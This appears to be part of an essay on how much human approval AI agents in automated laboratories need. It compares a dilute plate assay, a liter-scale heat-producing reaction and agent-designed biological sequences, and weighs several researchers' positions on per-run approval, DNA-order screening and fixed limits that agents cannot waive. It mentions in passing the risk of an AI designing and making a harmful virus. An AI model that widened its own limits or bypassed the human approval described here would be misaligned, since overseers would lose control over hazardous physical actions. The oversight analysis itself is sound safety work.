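| Feature | Dilute assay in a 384-well plate | Heat-producing reaction in one liter | Assay in which the agent may change a biological sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | Wasted plate or misleading result | Fire, burst vessel or injury | Ranges from a failed assay to the release of a harmful organism |
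| Reversibility | Repeat it, if enough sample remains | Little, once the reagents have mixed | Little, if an organism escapes and multiplies |
| Novelty | Known compounds | Known chemicals at an unfamiliar scale | Potentially new with each sequence |
| Cost of a run | Low | High | Low per well, higher per new sequence |
| Hazard as a rule | Mostly | Partly | Only within a narrow family of sequences |
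| Approval | Once per campaign | Every run at first | Each sequence, or a narrow family of sequences |

#### The dilute assay

If each well holds 50 microliters of a dilute, familiar mixture, the whole plate contains about 19 milliliters. Approving each well would take eight hours at 75 seconds per run, a figure estimated from the Liverpool chemists' time log. The reviewer would probably start approving wells without reading the details long before the end.

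A single approval can cover the compounds, the concentrations, the number of plates and the rule for discarding a result. The greater danger is a wrong result, for example from instrument drift, and controls on every plate would catch that better than 384 separate approvals.

Even in a small assay, a person should probably approve each plate if the wells contain tissue from a patient who can't give another sample, because a mistake would waste much more than reagents. Small volume alone also doesn't justify exempting a dilute solution of an extremely potent toxin from approval of every run.

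#### The liter-scale reaction

At 2.0 mol/L, the invented reaction from the overheating example would release 0.4 kilojoules in a one-milliliter vial and 400 kilojoules in a one-liter vessel, enough to heat 1.2 liters of water from 20 °C to boiling. Results from vials don't show that the larger vessel can remove this heat.

Per-run approval is also fairly easy here. If the vessel runs once a day, a chemist can approve the next run each morning without delaying it. The chemist should check the recipe, and also that the cooling and stirring work, that the vessel can release pressure safely, and that nobody is standing next to it.

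How the laboratory adds the reagents affects whether it can reverse a mistake. If a pump adds one reagent evenly over two hours and the reagent reacts immediately, stopping the pump after 12 minutes limits the heat released to 40 kilojoules. But if the reaction is slow to start, unreacted material builds up in the vessel and can release its heat after the pump has stopped.

An automatic shutdown is necessary even if a person approves every run, because a reaction can overheat faster than anyone can answer a message. After enough measurements at this scale, the laboratory could reasonably approve a small range of conditions instead of each run. It would return to approving each run if it changed the vessel or cooling system, because the old measurements might no longer apply.

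#### The changeable sequence

In the third case, an agent's experiments might range from adjusting a harmless fluorescent protein in a cell-free mixture to altering a gene in a virus that can reproduce. Tobias and Wahab point out that small quantities limit most chemical accidents but may not limit a biological release, because organisms multiply.

The number of possible sequences also grows quickly with each added substitution. A protein of 300 amino acids has 5,700 variants with one substitution and about 16 million with two. Unlike the heat calculation, a search over these variants has no single worst case to check, because a small change may alter what a protein does while a larger one has no effect.

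Approval makes the most sense before anyone produces the sequence. If each of 24 sequences fills 16 wells of a plate, a person makes 24 decisions instead of 384. Cong and colleagues recommend screening for pathogens when the agent orders the material, and that is also a natural point to hold the order until a person approves it.

For a harmless protein in a cell-free mixture, the reviewer could approve a family of variants once by specifying the original protein, the positions the agent may change and the maximum number of changes. Software would still screen each sequence. If a sequence could end up in an organism that reproduces, or could encode a toxin, a person with the right expertise should approve each new sequence before synthesis.

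This is stricter than some existing practice. In directed evolution, biologists make random changes to a gene and test thousands of variants without reading every sequence first. Those changes usually stay close to the original, and almost none of them were chosen for a purpose. An agent's variants can deserve more scrutiny because the agent can propose a distant sequence and keep improving it toward its objective. If the agent has to stay within the same narrow family, the case for approving each sequence is much weaker.

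The biosafety committee would also need to review the project where its rules apply. Under NIH's draft, a deliberately designed organism that doesn't exist in nature counts as novel, and the definition mentions synthetic biology combined with AI. If no containment level exists for such an organism, the committee can't approve the work until NIH authorizes one.

Cong told GEN that the risk of an AI causing physical harm, for example by designing and making a virus, appears relatively low because the AI would still need a human accomplice. A laboratory that lets an agent order DNA and send it straight to a robot removes part of that protection, which is a reason to keep a person between the design and the synthesis.

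### Where the positions conflict

Under all four positions, people remain responsible for the objective and the acceptable risk, and an agent may not widen its own limits. The dilute assay could run without approval of every well under all four, provided that Tobias and Wahab's "plan" can include ranges.

They disagree more about the liter-scale reaction. Tobias and Wahab could accept one approved plan for several runs if the code did not change. Cong and colleagues would require a person for a high-consequence step, even one already in the approved plan. Tang and colleagues would not let the agent work autonomously until the laboratory had tested the safety limits, but could relax this restriction later. Liu and colleagues' approach could not settle the question without a chemical hazard assessment.

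They also differ on what should trigger a person's involvement. The Toronto software refuses any request outside the limits, whether or not the agent notices anything unusual. Cong's approach relies more on recognizing that an action is ambiguous or surprising, which would cover problems that nobody wrote into the limits but could miss a mistake the agent is confident about. A laboratory can use both, as long as the agent can request extra approvals but can't waive any that the fixed limits require.
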